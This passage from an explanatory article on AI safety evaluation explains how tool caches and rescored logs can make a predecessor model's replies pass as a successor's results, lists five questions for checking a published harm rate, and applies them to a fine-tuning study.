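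The code also excuses developers from publishing summaries of their reports on models that qualify. Outsiders may therefore see the least evidence about the models whose developers relied most on earlier assessments. The AI Office receives more evidence, because the developer must justify the comparison in its report and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official could find out whether the outputs came from the reference model by asking which model wrote them.

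Under the code, if a developer fine-tunes a model already on the market and the change materially undermines the earlier case for its safety, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The European Commission also specifies that "model" means a single version when the code compares models, so a developer can't apply one version's good result to the whole family.

### Old replies from a cache

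Evaluation software can also mix up the two practices without anyone intending it. Many tools can save replies and use them again.

When a user rescores a log in UK AISI's Inspect, the default is to save a new file with "-scored" added to the name. The new file may be much more recent than the replies in it, so its date doesn't show when the model ran. According to UK AISI's *eval logs*, the log records the model and the creation time, and a reader should check these instead.

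Inspect also has an optional cache, which answers a request with a stored reply if certain details match those of an earlier request. UK AISI's list of these details consists of the model's name and web address, the full prompt, the generation settings, the available tools and the repetition number, and does not include the model's weights.

Suppose a developer runs the predecessor on its own server under the name "assistant", then loads the successor's weights under the same name and address and repeats the evaluation with the cache on. Every detail on the list matches, so Inspect returns the predecessor's replies. In the invented example, the judge would again label 12 of 1,000 replies harmful, and the log would record this as the successor's result, with the date of the new run. This is an inference from the documented rules, not a reported incident. The cache keeps replies for one week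 by default, but users can choose a longer period, such as four weeks.

The developer can prevent this by giving each checkpoint its own name or by leaving the cache off. Companies that host fine-tuned models usually give each one a new name, so the risk is greatest for developers who run their own servers.

Other tools draw the line between generation and scoring in different places:

- Hugging Face's *Caching System* describes how Lighteval, its evaluation library, stores a model's predictions and reuses them, for example to compare several metrics on the same outputs.
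- lmms-eval, a toolkit for models that handle images and video as well as text, records every reply but reuses only those from deterministic settings, according to lmms-eval's *Response Cache*. Old replies can therefore reappear in tests at temperature 0, but not in tests with random sampling.
- Braintrust's *re running scorers without re running tasks* explains how users of the company's commercial platform can select rows in a log and apply a new scorer to the existing outputs. A different part of the platform runs the whole row again.

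A developer who suspects that a successor's results came from a cache can compare the successor's reported replies with the predecessor's. At a temperature well above 0, two long replies almost never match word for word, so a match on most prompts is strong evidence of reuse, but short stock refusals can match by chance. Even at temperature 0, a complete match would be suspicious, since Larsen found that one unchanged model often failed to reproduce its own text exactly.

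### Five questions about a published score

A reader can usually find out which practice lies behind a score by asking five questions in this order:

1. Which model wrote the replies? The answer should name a checkpoint. "We evaluated the model on BeaverTails" doesn't settle it, but "we sampled one reply per prompt from the fine-tuned model" does.
2. When did it write them? If the replies are older than the successor, the successor can't have written them. The date of scoring doesn't help.
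3. With what settings? These include the system prompt, the temperature, the number of replies per prompt and any filter between the model and the user.
4. Who judged the replies? The answer should give the judge's version and instructions, and preferably its error rate on this model's replies.
5. Would the number change if a different model took the successor's place?

A "no" to the last question means the developer scored a fixed log, because the number would stay the same whichever model the developer had trained. A "yes" doesn't rule out a log, because the number also changes if the successor judges the logged replies or if the developer reweights them using the successor's probabilities. Readers also need the answer to the first question to tell these cases apart.

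| Who wrote the judged replies | Would the number change with another successor? | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| the successor | yes | a result for the successor on those prompts |
| the predecessor | no | a result for the predecessor, or for the judge |
| the predecessor | yes, because of the weights | an estimate for the successor from reweighted replies |
| the predecessor | yes, because the successor is the judge | a result for the successor as a judge |

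Replayed conversations belong in the first row, but the reader should still ask which model wrote the earlier turns.

If a report doesn't make clear whether the evaluation used a fixed prompt set or a fixed response log, a few randomly chosen prompts and replies, with the model's name and the time each reply was generated, would often be enough to tell. A developer that still has the evaluation's records can supply these in minutes, though it may have to withhold dangerous details.

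### The questions applied to one study

The study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues is a good test case because its sources include BeaverTails, which stores another model's replies, but the replies it tested came from the fine-tuned models. The researchers trained four models on each of five datasets, using four combinations of training settings, and tested a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 400 checkpoints. The original models answered the same prompts for comparison.

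The timing is clear without calendar dates. The harm rates are reported separately for each pass through the training data, so each checkpoint's responses must have been generated after that pass.

The sampling settings are harder to find. The method description covers the training settings in detail, including which layers the researchers changed, and refers to an appendix for the rest. A reader who wanted to reproduce the harm rates would need to look there for the sampling temperature.

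The study used Llama Guard 3 to judge harmfulness and a version of Mistral 7B, trained on 2,640 replies labelled by people, to judge compliance. The harmfulness judgments are the study's weak point, because Llama Guard has trouble with meaningless replies.

Qwen3 4B's harm rate varied with the training dataset even though the prompts and the judge stayed the same, so a different successor would change the reported rate. The reported rates are therefore results for the fine-tuned models, although the judge's errors make some of them doubtful.

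A developer can answer most of the five questions in a single sentence. In the invented example, a correct statement of the result from rerunning the prompts would be:

> In March, we sent our 1,000 stored prompts to the successor (checkpoint B, temperature 0.7, no filter). Version 2 of our judge labelled 47 of its new replies harmful (4.7%). When we reran the predecessor under the same settings, the judge labelled 12 of its replies harmful (1.2%).

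A correct statement of the result from the log would be:

> Version 2 of our judge labelled 12 (1.2%) of the predecessor's 1,000 replies from January as harmful. We have not yet run the successor on these prompts.
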